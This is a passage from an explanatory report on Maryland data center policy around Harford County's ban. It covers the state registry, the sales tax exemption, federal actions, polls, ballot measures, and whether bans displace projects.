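The most useful part of Moore's order for residents may be a public website, updated monthly, that will list each proposed data center with its developer, expected peak demand and expected water use. Nobody could check these facts about Mountain Branch. However, if the state lists only projects that have sought state permits or money, residents could still learn about the next data center from a rumor.

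Allison Colden, Maryland director of the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, an environmental group, called the order "a step in the right direction". She welcomed a single statewide standard for reviewing projects, but said that where, whether and how to build them remained a concern.

### The sales tax exemption

Moore also said he would ask the legislature to repeal a 2020 tax exemption for data centers. In most of the state, a data center qualifies by spending at least $5 million on equipment and creating five jobs. It then pays no sales tax on that equipment for ten years, or 20 if it spends at least $250 million.

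Maryland's sales tax is 6%, so the exemption is worth a lot to a hyperscale developer. A 100-megawatt site might hold $1 billion of ordinary cloud servers or $3 billion of AI servers. Without the exemption, sales tax on the initial purchase would be $60 million or $180 million. If the operator replaced a fifth of the servers each year, it would owe another $12 million or $36 million annually, roughly what the site might pay Harford in property tax.

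None of the money raised by repealing Maryland's sales tax exemption for data centers would go directly to Harford, because Maryland counties do not collect a sales tax. Repeal would make the state less attractive to developers, and so discourage some construction in counties that don't have a ban. House Bill 560, which would have repealed the exemption, died in committee in 2026. The Data Center Alliance called the exemption a "vital draw" and said that the state would lose jobs and revenue without it.

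That warning was more convincing when other states were competing to offer tax breaks. McGuireWoods counted at least 12 states that had frozen their tax breaks by late summer 2026, and Pennsylvania now gives its exemption to new applicants only if they meet the state's data center standards. Delaware, a short drive from Harford, has no sales tax, so a developer who cared mainly about this tax could still go there.

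Legislators repealing the exemption would have to decide what happens to data centers that already have it. Ending it only for new data centers would be easier to defend as fair, but it would leave existing operators with an advantage over later competitors.

### Plans for the 2027 session

The legislature will face Moore's tax proposal in its next session, which begins in January 2027. Conduit Street said the counties would press for a meaningful local role and ways to hold developers to their promises. Cornell's group also plans to take its campaign for a statewide ban to the legislature.

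These demands could conflict. A law that guaranteed each county the final say would protect both Harford's ban and Frederick's decision to allow a hyperscale campus. A statewide ban would make Harford's unnecessary, but the counties' association would have trouble supporting one because it represents counties that want data centers as well as those that don't.

A county can also tie its own rules to the state's. Frederick County will require developers to show that they have joined the state registry before their projects advance through county review, MeriTalk SLG reported. If the registry does not open until July 2027, that requirement could delay projects for months after Frederick's pause expires. Harford could adopt the same requirement if it ever allowed data centers.

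### Federal action

No federal law overriding local limits on data centers appears to have passed as of early December 2026.

The Trump administration treats data centers as a national interest, mainly because it sees AI as a race with China. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order that speeds up federal permits for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand and directs agencies to make federal land available for them. The order does not change county zoning on private land. In Harford, it could affect Aberdeen Proving Ground, where the county already has little power to enforce its ban.

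In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draft a federal law that would override many state laws on AI. The order excluded state rules on data center infrastructure from that proposal, apart from general permitting reforms. The exception for permitting leaves some room for a later attempt to limit local rules, but Congress would have to act, because a president cannot cancel a county's zoning law by executive order.

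Congress already lets a company with federal approval for an interstate gas pipeline take private land for it, even if the county objects. The argument for treating data centers the same way is that the whole country gains from AI while the harms fall on the neighbors, so local governments will refuse too many. But a pipeline has to cross particular counties to reach its customers, while most data centers could go in many places, so one county's refusal of a data center does much less harm to the country.

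The bills McGuireWoods described would restrict the industry or protect electricity customers. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a national moratorium on new data centers in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with a House version in June. The moratorium would override the choices of counties that want data centers. In July a House committee unanimously approved the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns who pays for data centers' power.

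MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found in the spring that federal encouragement had had little effect on state politicians, even in states whose leaders usually side with Trump. It counted 27 states considering bills on large electricity customers. An override might also strengthen opposition. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, consulted more than 150 people from industry, government and local communities, and warned that ignoring residents' concerns could deprive future projects of their "social license" (S&P Global).

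### Polls

Three-quarters of Marylanders are concerned about data centers, and nearly half are very concerned, according to a 2026 survey by the polling firm Zenith Research. WCBM's *Maryland data center debate intensifies as local rules diverge* (2026) reported that more than 60% of Democrats, Republicans and independents in the survey were concerned. Electricity use and utility bills were the most common main worry, chosen by 39%. Adam Carlson of Zenith said people saw data centers as "a cost-of-living issue".

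Sampling error is unlikely to explain a result that large, since even a poll of 500 people would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The choice of questions is a bigger concern, because someone can worry about data centers and still want one built under strict rules, as Ryan Ambrose's union does. The 75% therefore includes people who might have preferred any of the three positions in Harford.

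The poll is also a poor guide to opinion in Harford. The county has about 4% of the state's population, so a statewide sample of 500 would include only about 20 of its residents.

A Gallup poll on a question closer to Harford's found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their own communities (McGuireWoods). Together, the two polls make it likely that most people in Harford supported keeping a hyperscale campus out. They do not show whether residents preferred a permanent ban to a pause, or wanted the ban to cover small telephone buildings.

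### Ballot measures and elections

Voters have opposed data centers even more decisively than poll respondents have. In June, 88% of those voting in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban, the first in the country to pass by popular vote. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, with various restrictions. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news outlet Capital B.

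These results are good evidence that opposition is strong and widespread where it is organized. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people, and towns that are content with their data centers have no reason to hold a vote.

The votes also don't show whether the voters' fears are correct. Many opponents cited utility bills, but a town in PJM's region could vote unanimously for a ban and see almost no change in its bills. A vote is much better evidence on questions such as whether people want to live near an industrial site, since that depends on what they value.

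Harford residents never voted directly on the ban. They elected a county executive and council on November 3, but those races are a poor test of support for it. All seven sitting council members had voted for the ban, so voters who disliked it had no incumbent who had opposed it to support. People also choose candidates based on other issues, such as schools and taxes. The election matters more for whether the county keeps or rewrites the law.

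### Whether bans move projects elsewhere

There is little systematic evidence on where refused projects go. The most quoted figure is that local opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centers. McGuireWoods presents this as a result of the bans and restrictions of 2026, but the figure comes from a 2025 report by Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, and covers May 2024 to March 2025. Of the total, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion delayed. The figure does not show how much of the blocked investment went to another site.

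A data center project that one local government rejects can continue under another. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue. The refusal led the developer to switch to a design that used much less water, but the developer kept the site, which was in the surrounding county, and the city lost the chance to set conditions for the project.

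Microsoft dropped a proposed data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. A few months later, the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant approved 15 more Microsoft data centers. It is hard to tell whether any of them replaced the one in Caledonia, since Microsoft was already building in Mount Pleasant.

A data center can still be built where an earlier developer dropped its plans. After Aligned Data Centers gave up on Frederick County, Maryland loosened its generator rules, and by February 2026 crews were building a data center near Adamstown, where Aligned had planned its own (The BayNet). If a future council repealed Harford's ban, a different company could take up the Mountain Branch site.

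A developer turned away from Joppa would have fewer alternatives now than a year ago. At least 15 Maryland jurisdictions have paused approvals. New York has stopped issuing state permits for hyperscale data centers for up to a year, and Texas has paused new connections to its grid. As more places refuse data centers, each additional ban is more likely to delay or stop a project than to move it to a neighboring jurisdiction.

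Where a company builds instead also depends on the type of data center. One for training AI models can be far from its users, so it might be built outside PJM's territory. Many cloud services need to be near major cities and network hubs, so their data centers are more likely to end up elsewhere in PJM's territory, where Harford's residents would still share the costs.

Maryland's registry could provide better evidence. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project, and the new law makes them report those duplicate requests. If the Public Service Commission published how many refused projects had a second site and whether that site was in PJM's territory, counties could judge how often a ban reduces construction rather than moving it elsewhere.
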